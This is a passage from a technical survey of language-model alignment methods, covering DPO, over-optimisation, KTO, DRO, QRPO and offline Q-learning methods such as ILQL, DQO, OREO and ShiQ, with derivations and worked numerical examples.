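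Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a good reply to part of this objection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They point out that engineers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses are roughly a sample from the reference model. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over such a sample is minus a KL divergence, which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the three-response example, the average under the optimal policy is 0.5 × 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.620 = −0.120, so even perfect training lowers it. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as this average fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further.

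*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why some decreases in probability are legitimate. It proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response truly wins more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts. A response can win its comparison even when the implicit reward overestimates how often it wins.

So a falling average is not proof of failure. But this argument does not cover a shift from "No" to "Yes" or from refusing to complying, where it matters which responses gain probability. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence in DPO's objective to counter the tendency of both probabilities to go to zero.

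### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation means that a policy keeps improving by the measure used in training while its real quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the second model and tracked the gold score.

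DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its inventors noticed a slight late decline in their dialogue results and left open whether it would have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues then trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

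The curves followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO-style training:

R = d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

For example, with a = 2 and b = 1, quality peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting level at 54.6. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, and the largest model was the most resistant. Weaker models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline in quality.

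One cause is the shape of the DPO loss. Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so there is no limit on the gap in the data, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the loss with (gap − 1)², which rises again once the gap exceeds 1. In these experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less.

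PPO over-optimises too, and a larger β, a larger model or an earlier stop all help with the problem in DPO. But it is hard to choose when to stop, because Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and either its DPO loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward. An engineer therefore has to generate responses and judge them, which brings back some of the work that DPO avoids. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) proposes versions of both families that target over-optimisation, mislabelled preferences and long-windedness.

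### When the model can't represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, as a result, DPO is no longer equivalent to training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Of the implicit rewards the policy can represent, DPO instead finds the one that best predicts the comparisons, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

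Their counterexample has three responses: a good one with reward 1, the best one with reward 2 and a bad one with reward 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses weights of e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, in that order, so raising θ makes the good response more likely and the best one less likely. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.

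Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the good response and the bad one, and β is 2. DPO sets θ to 0.5 so that the difference between their implicit rewards, βθ, equals the true difference of 1. The probability of the best response falls from 0.333 to 0.186, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. The policy that maximises the shared objective has a θ of about −0.33 and an expected reward of 1.13. DPO therefore moves θ in the wrong direction, even though every comparison is informative and the example assumes unlimited data. If most comparisons had been between the good response and the best one, θ would have been −0.25 and the expected reward 1.09.

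Two-stage training avoids this when its reward model is accurate, because it weights responses by how often the policy produces them rather than how often annotators compared them. Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable amount to the implicit reward of every stored response, so the policy doesn't have to fit every comparison by itself. A penalty restricts these amounts to reward changes that would leave the optimal policy the same, at least for small updates.

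They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several scored responses per prompt, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The original model scored 25.4 per cent, DPO 27.1 and AuxDPO 39.3. When training used pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 and AuxDPO 52.0. The gains are large, but the experiments did not include PPO, so they don't show that AuxDPO reaches PPO's solution in a real model. MMLU-Pro also tests alignment with preferences only indirectly. It is unclear how often a model with billions of parameters faces a trade-off as stark as the one in the counterexample.

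### KTO: learning from one response at a time

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. Its name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With the default settings, the loss is

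- 1 − σ(β(ln(π/π_ref) − z₀)) for a desirable response;
- 1 − σ(β(z₀ − ln(π/π_ref))) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ stands for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If training raises the probability of a desirable response only by making the policy diverge everywhere, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve. Sampling responses to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt and averaging the log-ratios. It uses this average for the whole batch, or zero if the average is negative.

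DPO's weight on a pair approaches 1 when the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order by a wide margin, whereas KTO's updates shrink towards zero when a response's implicit reward is very high or very low. KTO therefore largely ignores a response labelled desirable if its implicit reward is very low. This protects it from wrong labels, but it may also skip correct examples that are hard to learn.

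Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single labelled responses and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 per cent on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0 with DPO, up from 39.0. With only one response per prompt, KTO still reached 50.0. On a different dataset, KTO with one response per prompt used 72 per cent less data than DPO and won 63.1 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuning targets, against DPO's 60.0. The margins of error overlap, so this result shows only that KTO kept up with DPO.

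They also prove that DPO's optimal policy can favour a response that most annotators reject. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer one response, but the reference model is 100 times more likely to produce the other. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the other response remains more likely. This is a weak objection to DPO in particular, because the KL penalty causes the result and PPO has the same optimal policy under the same preferences.

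### Deriving DRO

KTO uses a single reference point for a batch of unrelated prompts, even though a typical response may deserve a high score on an easy question and a low score on a hard one. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates a separate value for each prompt. Its method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), is unrelated to distributionally robust optimisation, which has the same initials.

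DRO begins with the same rearranged formula as DPO. Since V(x) = β ln Z(x), the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) − V(x) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = 0

for every response. DPO removes V by subtracting one response's equation from another's. DRO keeps V, trains a network to estimate it, and minimises the average of

½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))²

over stored prompts, responses and scores. Richemond and colleagues call the practical version, which trains a policy and a value network together, DRO-V.

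In the three-response example, the error at the optimum is 1 − 0.620 − 0.380 = 0 for A and 0 − 0.620 + 0.620 = 0 for B and C. Before training, all log-ratios are zero. If the stored responses came from the reference model, the best estimate of V is their average reward, 0.5. The initial errors are therefore +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so training makes A more likely and B and C less likely. As the policy improves, V rises from 0.5 to 0.620 and the errors shrink to zero.

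Each response has a definite target. The loss pushes A's log-ratio back down if it rises above 0.380, whereas DPO's loss on a pair with one verdict would keep rewarding a wider gap. Matrenok and colleagues argue that such targets counter displacement, because lowering two responses' probabilities at different rates isn't enough to reduce the loss.

### When the solution is unique

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and its value function minimise the DRO loss, and that they are the only solution if the stored data cover the same responses that the reference model can produce. The proof is short. The loss is an average of squares, so it can be zero only if the error is zero for every covered response. That forces

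π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x)) / β).

If this holds for all possible responses, only one V makes their probabilities add up to 1, and that V determines a single policy. A practical benefit is that training can update the two networks separately, without enforcing any link between them.

The condition about coverage does real work in this proof. Suppose that the data contain A and B but never C. The equation then fixes the probabilities of A and B for any given V, and C simply receives whatever remains. All of the following have zero loss:

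| V | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.506 | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 |
| 0.620 (correct) | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.110 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.775 |

In the last row, the best response is much less likely than under the reference model. Absolute scores therefore reduce the risk of displacement only if something else keeps V accurate. Xu and colleagues' proof that DPO can favour unseen responses relies on a similar gap in coverage.

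No dataset contains every possible response to a prompt, and Richemond and colleagues designed DRO for datasets with only one response per prompt. With a flexible enough value network, training could reach zero loss by setting V equal to each response's reward, without changing the policy. DRO therefore depends on the value network being unable to memorise every prompt. The network then has to learn from similar prompts what reward to expect, so that a response can be better or worse than expected.

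### Why V is more than a baseline

In PPO, subtracting a value from the reward reduces noise without changing the average update, because the responses come from the current policy. With stored responses from elsewhere, the value affects the direction of training.

To see why, suppose that A, B and C all earn a reward of 1. Since no response is better than another, the policy should stay at the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the stored data are 80 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 10 per cent C. If V is 0, every stored response has a reward above V, and because most of them are A, the average update raises A and lowers B and C, so the model imitates the dataset. If V is 2, every reward is below V and the average update lowers A instead. Only the correct value, V = 1, leaves the policy unchanged. If the responses had come from the policy itself, the average update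 would have been zero for any V.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the error that a poor estimate of V can cause in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound grows with the error in V and with 1/β, so an accurate V matters more when the penalty is weak. It also depends on how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of the model that produced the data.

DRO's penalty also depends on which policy produced the stored responses. It is half the squared log-ratio, averaged over those responses, and its gradient matches that of the KL divergence only when the responses come from the current policy.

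### How well DRO works

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged which of two responses was more helpful.

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

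DRO-V beat KTO in both direct comparisons, by margins well above the reported standard deviations of about 1 point. KTO was tested with three values of β, while DRO-V used a default of 1, which if anything favours KTO. But KTO did best at 5, the highest value tested, so a higher one might have helped. KTO also had less information to learn from, because it used only whether a score was above the batch average, while DRO-V used the score itself. DRO-V's lead was smaller on the larger model, and the tests included neither DPO nor PPO.

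Shorter runs of 10,000 steps tested the design of the value network. DRO-V won 76.6 per cent of comparisons with the starting model when it used separate networks for policy and value, but 55.5 per cent when one network did both jobs. Keeping separate networks but using a single value for the whole batch gave 72.1 per cent, which supports estimating V separately. DRO was less sensitive to its learning rates. The win rate stayed between 73.7 and 78.9 per cent when both rates were changed together between 0.00001 and 0.0005.

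Faye and colleagues have since tested DRO on larger models, again with UltraFeedback. On Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, its responses were slightly closer to the dataset's best ones than KTO's. On Mistral-7B, DRO scored 0.326 and KTO 0.319 on a measure of overlapping wording. However, DRO's policies moved steadily away from the reference model, especially on LLaMA and Qwen. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, Faye and colleagues' own method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), beat DRO about 89 per cent of the time.

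That result probably overstates DRO's weakness. Every method used the same β and a learning rate of 0.0001, which is 20 times what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on models of this size. RPO's lead was much smaller on four other benchmarks, where GPT-4o preferred RPO's responses to DRO's in 52.1 to 59.5 per cent of comparisons on these models. RPO also has a theoretical problem, because it estimates Z by summing π_ref · exp(r/β) over the stored responses to a prompt, as if no others were possible. In theory, its loss is lowest when the policy gives all its probability to those few responses.

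Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating V altogether. Sampling is a poor way to find Z, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were, so Z is known exactly:

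Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, V is 0.770 for every prompt, so training makes a response more likely only if it beats more than 77 per cent of the reference model's responses. A response that beats 90 per cent has a target log-ratio of 1.3, so its probability should rise by a factor of 3.7. The drawback is having to sample and score reference responses before training.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO passed 32.7 per cent of test cases on LeetCode programming problems, compared with 30.2 per cent for DPO and 20.9 per cent for the starting model. QRPO also did better than DPO on chat and showed less bias towards long responses. This is good evidence that regression on single scored responses can work at that scale. The evidence for DRO is only indirect, because the comparison didn't include it and DRO has to learn the V that QRPO can calculate.

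At larger scale, then, DRO has been tested once on preference data, by the developers of a rival method, and Ji and colleagues used it as a baseline for DQO on mathematics. They also point out that when each step of a solution has its own score, DRO can only add the scores up, a limit that better estimates of V would not remove. A response with step scores of 1, 1 and 0 gets the same total as one with 0, 1 and 1, so the policy learns nothing about where either went wrong.

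## Offline Q-learning: learning the value of each token from stored responses

DRO computes one value and one error for a whole response. Offline Q-learning methods also use stored responses, but they estimate a value after every token. Q-learning is an older family of reinforcement-learning methods that estimate how good each action is and use those estimates to choose actions. Ji and colleagues applied it to mathematical reasoning with DQO. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a closely related method, OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization).

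### The argument for token values

The two teams' reasoning has four steps:

1. A long solution usually succeeds or fails at a few particular points.
2. A single score for the finished response does not show where those points are.
3. Sampling new responses throughout training, as PPO does, is expensive.
4. Training should therefore use stored responses to learn how much each token helps or hurts.

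Wang and colleagues say that the correctness of a solution often depends on a few key tokens. Ji and colleagues call an error in a long chain of reasoning almost fatal, which is too strong for a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes, but the argument does not depend on that claim. A value measures the chance of eventual success, so a mistake that the model usually corrects lowers it only slightly.

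A single score reveals little about a response, but many scores together reveal more. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training problem. If most of those with a certain opening succeed while the rest fail, the scores are already evidence for that opening. Even DRO can use this evidence, because it raises the opening's probability with each success and lowers it with each failure. Token values are supposed to extract the same information with less noise.

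Wang and colleagues describe PPO as prohibitively expensive for most users. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) makes a similar case for training reasoning models offline, where engineers sample responses once and can then train on them many times. It concludes that this works best for refining models that are already strong. Offline training can still involve sampling from the model being trained, as it did for Ji and colleagues, but engineers don't need to keep sampling as the model changes.

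The last step also assumes that a network can learn accurate values, which is less certain. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) examines why value functions have been less useful for language models than in classical reinforcement learning. It gives the value model several other responses and their rewards, which makes the model's predictions more accurate. The policy doesn't need these extra responses at test time because only training uses the value model. The method beat baselines that trained only a policy, so part of the problem seems to be how engineers usually train value models.

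### The soft Bellman equation

All the newer methods are based on one equation, which comes from applying the whole-response solution to one token at a time, starting from the last token. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) prove it this way in *ShiQ*.

When a response needs only one more token, choosing that token is like choosing a whole response from a short list, so the whole-response formulas for the optimal policy and its value apply.

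Now go back one token. A token chosen here earns its own reward, if it has one, and leads to a position whose value is known from the previous calculation. Its total worth is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

where s is the text so far, a is the token and s′ is the text with the token added. Using Q in place of r gives the optimal choice at this position:

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β), where

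V(s) = β ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β).

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, which a computer can handle easily, unlike a sum over every possible response. Repeating the calculation eventually reaches the prompt. Taking logarithms and replacing Q by r + V(s′) gives the soft Bellman equation:

β ln(π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The optimal policy therefore makes a token more likely than the reference model does if the token improves the expected outcome, and less likely if it worsens it. V is zero after the last token.

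The value V is called "soft" because it gives extra weight to high Q-values without ignoring the others. Ordinary Q-learning instead sets the value of a position to the highest Q-value available there. The soft value approaches that maximum as β shrinks and the average Q-value under the reference model as β grows.

In the three-response example, A and B share a first token, a, and C begins with b. Along A, the value rises from 0.620 at the prompt to 0.729 after a, and the response then earns its reward of 1. With β at 1, the equation gives the following for each token:

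| Token | V before | Reward + V after | Change | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.620 | 0 + 0.729 | 0.109 | 0.8 | 0.892 |
| b | 0.620 | 0 + 0 | −0.620 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
| A's ending, after a | 0.729 | 1 + 0 | 0.271 | 0.625 | 0.819 |
| B's ending, after a | 0.729 | 0 + 0 | −0.729 | 0.375 | 0.181 |

Each optimal probability is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of the change. The changes add up to 0.109 + 0.271 = 0.380 for A and 0.109 − 0.729 = −0.620 for B. The value after a cancels in each sum, so the log-ratios, and therefore the optimum, are the same as in the whole-response solution.

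For the bad response B, a whole-response method gives only a target log-ratio of −0.620. The separate token-level changes also show that B started well and went wrong at its second token.

Conversely, if a policy and a set of values satisfy the equation for every position and every token, they are optimal. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues proved this for a similar objective in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and Wang and colleagues adapted the proof to language models. We can therefore look for the optimum by training the policy and values to reduce the equation's error.

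As with DRO, this guarantee depends on what the stored responses cover. If they never include C, the data determine the probabilities of the two endings after a but not the probability of a itself. Splitting responses into tokens therefore doesn't solve this coverage problem.

The equation also holds over longer stretches. Adding it up from position t to the end gives

V(s_t) = R_t − β · (the sum of the log-ratios from t onward),

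where R_t is the remaining reward. This is true of every continuation, including bad ones. For A, the value at the prompt is 1 − 0.380 = 0.620, and for B it is 0 + 0.620. Nachum and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning has no sound equivalent. There, the value at the prompt would be 1, the best reward available, and a stored response that ended in B would misleadingly suggest 0. In the soft version, B's log-ratio makes up the difference exactly. This is why these methods can, in principle, learn from complete responses written by any model.

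### Why ordinary Q-learning suits language models badly

Ordinary Q-learning trains a network so that Q(s, a) matches the reward plus the highest Q-value at the next position. Clavier and colleagues give three reasons why this transfers poorly to language models.

The first is the number of networks. Some reinforcement-learning methods with critics use as many as five, which is manageable for small game-playing networks but not for models with billions of parameters. Some Q-learning methods also need extra networks whenever the trained model generates text.

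Q-values are also hard to initialise. A pretrained model's probabilities make a good starting policy, but its logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, make poor starting Q-values because pretraining doesn't train them to represent future rewards.

Finally, a reward at the end of a response takes many updates to affect the Q-values of the earliest tokens. In the simplest case, the first update changes only the last token's Q-value, the second changes the Q-value of the token before it, and so on. In a 500-token response, the reward would take 500 updates to affect the first token's Q-value.

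In *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) note that Q-learning can be unstable because the network's own estimates supply its training targets, especially when nearly every reward is zero. They also note that each update directly adjusts the Q-value of only one token out of a vocabulary of thousands. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) point out that Q-learning usually needs a new output layer with random weights, so the model keeps its internal representation of the text but loses the token probabilities it learned in pretraining.

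Exploration is also a problem in online training. *QLASS* (2025) compares the 18 actions in an Atari game with the unlimited number of texts a language agent could write. Trying actions at random can work in the game, but random text almost never earns a reward. Training on stored responses avoids this problem because a competent model has already written them.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes learning a Q-function from stored mathematics solutions and generating text from that function alone. The output often degenerated into repeated tokens. The researchers suspected that adding rewards to quantities that had represented token probabilities damaged the model's command of language, so they kept a separate policy and used the Q-function only to improve that policy.

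### ILQL: changing probabilities during generation

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) also keeps a separate language model. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) first fine-tune a model on the stored text with supervised learning. They then train a second model to estimate Q and V at every token, and use these estimates to adjust the first model's probabilities during generation. The second model's training targets come from a slowly updated copy of that model. All of their models started from GPT-2 small.

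Estimating the best available Q-value is difficult when the data contain only some of the possible tokens. Q-values for missing tokens are guesses, and taking the maximum would tend to pick the largest overestimate. ILQL therefore uses only stored tokens and fits V with an expectile loss, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If stored tokens at some position have Q-values of 0 and 1 equally often, an ordinary squared loss gives V = 0.5. Penalising underestimates nine times as much gives V = 0.9, close to the maximum.

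Snell and colleagues use film reviews to show why the maximum matters. Positive reviews usually begin "The movie was" and negative ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first opening always leads to a score of 0.7, while the second leads to 0.1 nine times out of ten and otherwise to 1. The second opening averages only 0.19, so a method that predicts average outcomes would avoid it. Q-learning would choose it because its best continuation scores 1. The second opening's soft value is 0.77 at β = 0.1 but only 0.24 at β = 1, where the penalty for steering towards the rare continuation outweighs the higher score.

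To generate text, ILQL multiplies each token's probability under the fine-tuned model by exp(w(Q − V)) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Snell and colleagues write w as β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the shared objective, because a larger w moves the text further from the fine-tuned model.

The formula looks like the one for the optimal policy, but the Q-values differ because they leave out the penalty on later tokens. In the three-response example, if V equals the highest Q-value and w is 1, the first token a has a Q-value of 1 and b has 0. The adjusted model then produces A with probability 0.750, compared with 0.731 for the optimal policy. ILQL computes a's Q-value as if the best ending will follow, although the adjusted model will sometimes write B's ending instead.

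Another risk is boosting a very unlikely token whose Q-value is wrong. ILQL reduces this risk by adding a small loss that raises the Q-values of tokens in the data relative to those of all other tokens. Snell and colleagues also tried training a policy from the Q-values, but found this somewhat unstable.

Clavier and colleagues object that ILQL needs extra output layers, a second copy of the value model and the original language model during generation, and that it passes rewards back only one token at a time. Hong and colleagues' method, Q-SFT, avoids new output layers by treating token probabilities as conservative estimates of Q-values. It trains them with a weighted version of the supervised loss. If total rewards are at most 1 and Q-values are not negligible, a token's probability ends up between its true Q-value and that value multiplied by the token's frequency in the data. According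 to Clavier and colleagues, Q-SFT still uses a second copy of the network in training and the reference model in generation, and it is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy.

### DQO: a policy that contains the Q-function

DQO trains the policy directly, so generating text needs no other model. It adapts soft actor-critic, a method that normally trains a policy, a Q-network and a value network. Ji and colleagues removed the Q-network by defining

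Q(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + V(s).

This definition of Q includes an extra term, β ln π_ref(a | s), because the reward includes the reference model's log-probability. Without that term, the definition becomes Q = β ln(π/π_ref) + V, which is the optimal policy's formula rearranged.

Substituting this definition into soft actor-critic's two losses gives the same squared error in both:

(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) − β ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)))².

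This is the error in the soft Bellman equation. One loss uses this error to adjust the policy, and the other uses it to adjust the value network. If a token turns out better than expected, training raises both its probability and the value of the position before it.

DRO is the special case of DQO in which the whole response counts as one action. The position before that action is the prompt, and nothing follows the response, so V(s′) is zero and DQO's loss becomes Richemond and colleagues' loss, apart from a factor of one half. Adding DQO's errors for all the tokens in a response also gives DRO's error, because the intermediate values cancel. DRO requires only that this sum be zero, whereas DQO requires every token's error to be zero.

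The target in the basic loss depends on V(s′), which is unreliable early in training, so Ji and colleagues replaced V(s′) with a λ-return, a weighted average of estimates that cover different numbers of future tokens. A five-token estimate takes the rewards minus the penalties for the next five tokens, then adds the value network's forecast for the rest. DQO worked best at λ = 1, where the average reduces to the remaining reward minus the remaining penalties.

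The choice of λ affects how the method assigns credit. Suppose that training on the three-response example is just beginning. The policy equals the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero, and the value network correctly predicts average rewards of 0.5 at the prompt, 0.625 after a and 0 after b. The errors are then:

| Token | Basic loss | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, in response A | +0.125 | +0.5 |
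| A's ending | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| a, in response B | +0.125 | −0.5 |
| B's ending | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| b, in response C | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the basic loss, a counts as a good start even when the response failed. At λ = 1, the failure of B counts against a. As with PPO's advantage estimates, the two versions give the same result on average (0.625 × 0.5 − 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.125), but the λ = 1 version is noisier. DQO's best version is therefore less precise about individual tokens, but it avoids relying on an inaccurate value network.

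DQO also adds importance weighting, because the stored responses came from the reference model but the value function should describe what the current policy would do. It multiplies each response's losses by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and caps this weight at e, about 2.7.

The maximum matters because ratios for long responses can become extreme. If every token in a 500-token response becomes 1 per cent more likely, the response becomes 145 times as likely, and DQO cuts the weight to 2.7. If every token instead becomes 1 per cent less likely, the weight falls to 0.007. DQO sets no minimum, so the response then hardly counts. Clavier and colleagues criticise the weights for adding variance.

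In theory, the weights are unnecessary. The soft Bellman equation holds for every response, so at the optimum all errors are zero and weighting them changes nothing. But a real network can't reduce every error to zero, so the weights determine how much each error counts in training. Ji and colleagues got better results with them, while OREO and ShiQ do without them.

The DQO paper is cited under two names because its author order changed. An early version listed Guanlin Liu first, and Wang and colleagues cite it as Liu et al. The later version, which has a note that Liu and Kaixuan Ji contributed equally, lists Ji first, so Clavier and colleagues cite it as Ji et al.

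### OREO: checking the equation over the rest of the response

OREO comes from path consistency learning, the method that Nachum and colleagues built on the multi-token version of the soft Bellman equation. It trains a policy and a separate value network. At each position t, it computes the error

V(s_t) − R_t + β · (the sum of the log-ratios from t onward)

and minimises its square. If the response earns a reward only at the end, R_t is that reward at every position. The reward therefore reaches the first token in a single update.

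Applied directly, this loss would count later tokens more often than earlier ones. In a 100-token response, the last token appears in all 100 errors and the first in only one. OREO therefore treats the log-ratios after position t as constants when it updates the policy, so the error at position t adjusts the probability of only the token at that position. It also adds a small penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model at each position, which helps keep training stable.

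OREO and DQO are almost the same method despite their different origins. Wang and colleagues note that special cases of the two objectives match. When λ is 1, DQO's targets, like OREO's, are the final reward minus the remaining penalties, and both methods treat those targets as constants. The main remaining differences are DQO's importance weights and OREO's extra KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues also defined two variants of DQO. One treats a complete reasoning step, such as a line of arithmetic, as a single action. The other applies the policy loss only at the prompt, which makes it DRO's loss with an extra KL penalty. Comparing the second variant with standard DQO isolates the effect of token-level training better than comparing DQO with DRO, because the rest of the method stays the same.

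Wang and colleagues use the same soft Bellman equation to explain DPO's weakness. Summing the equation over the whole response gives the relation from which DPO starts, and they conclude that DPO discards the conditions on individual tokens.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues interpret the same mathematics more favourably. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function. Any language model is therefore optimal for some set of token rewards, and DPO learns such a set implicitly. The two accounts are compatible because a DPO-trained model contains token-level rewards, but the DPO loss depends only on their total for each response.

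OREO's value network can guide generation after training. For a mathematics problem, the policy can write several possible next steps, and the system continues from those with the highest values. Generation without this search needs only the policy.

The exact solution gives the value under the optimal policy, which can be much higher than the current success rate. With β set to 0.03, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that the reference model solves one time in ten has an optimal value of 1 + 0.03 × ln 0.1 = 0.93. To satisfy the equation, a failed response would need a log-ratio of about −31, which means becoming roughly 30 trillion times less likely. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics for one or two passes over the data, which is unlikely to produce so large a change. The values OREO learns therefore probably lie between the starting model's success rate and the optimal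 value.

### ShiQ: values from the model's own logits

ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", gets rid of the value network. Nachum and colleagues had already shown that one model can represent both the policy and the values, and Guo and colleagues had used the idea to generate text. A language model turns its logits ℓ(s, a) into probabilities by the formula

π(a | s) = exp(ℓ(s, a) − v(s)), where v(s) = ln Σ exp(ℓ(s, a)).

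The policy depends only on the differences between logits at the same position. Their overall level, which v measures, does not affect the text, so it can represent the value.

Clavier and colleagues make three changes to the soft Bellman equation to get their final method, and each change addresses one of their objections to ordinary Q-learning.

ShiQ first removes the need for a second model during generation. If the logits were plain Q-values, the optimal policy would be proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/β), so generating text would require running the reference model alongside the trained one. ShiQ includes the reference model's log-probabilities in the logits, so the trained model can generate text on its own.

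The next change fixes the starting point. Suppose that every reward is zero. The reference model is then already optimal, and training should leave it alone. But the overall level of a pretrained model's logits is arbitrary. Logits of 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, yet v is 2.3 in the first case and 12.3 in the second. If these occurred at neighbouring positions, the loss would treat the difference as a large error and change the model for no reason. ShiQ therefore measures the value relative to the reference model:

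V(s) = β(v(s) − v_ref(s)).

This is zero everywhere at the start, so zero rewards produce no update. The change does not affect which policy is optimal.

Lastly, ShiQ adds up the equation from each position to the end of the response, as OREO does, so that a final reward reaches every token at once. For each position t, the loss is the square of

R_t − β · (the sum of the log-ratios from t onward) − β(v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)).

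This is OREO's error, with its sign reversed, and with the value network replaced by the shift in the logits' overall level.

In the three-response example with β at 1, each token's optimal logit is its reference logit plus its Q-value. At the prompt, the logit for a rises by 0.729 and the logit for b does not change. After a, the logit for A's ending rises by 1 and the logit for B's ending does not change. If the reference logits for a and b are ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, the new ones are 0.506 and −1.609, so the probability of a is 0.892, as before. The log-sum-exp of the logits at the prompt rises by 0.620, which is the prompt's value.

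Guo and colleagues' earlier method differs in rewarding randomness instead of closeness to a reference model, which made sense because they also trained models from scratch. It also keeps a slowly updated copy of the network to supply targets, which Clavier and colleagues consider a waste of memory. Both methods avoid one fault of ordinary Q-learning because changing one token's log-probability involves the logits of all the tokens at that position.

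ShiQ can also treat the response as a single action. Its loss is then the same as DRO's, up to a constant factor, except that β(v(x) − v_ref(x)) replaces the value network. Clavier and colleagues, who include DRO's first author, present this as an alternative to DRO that needs fewer computing resources.

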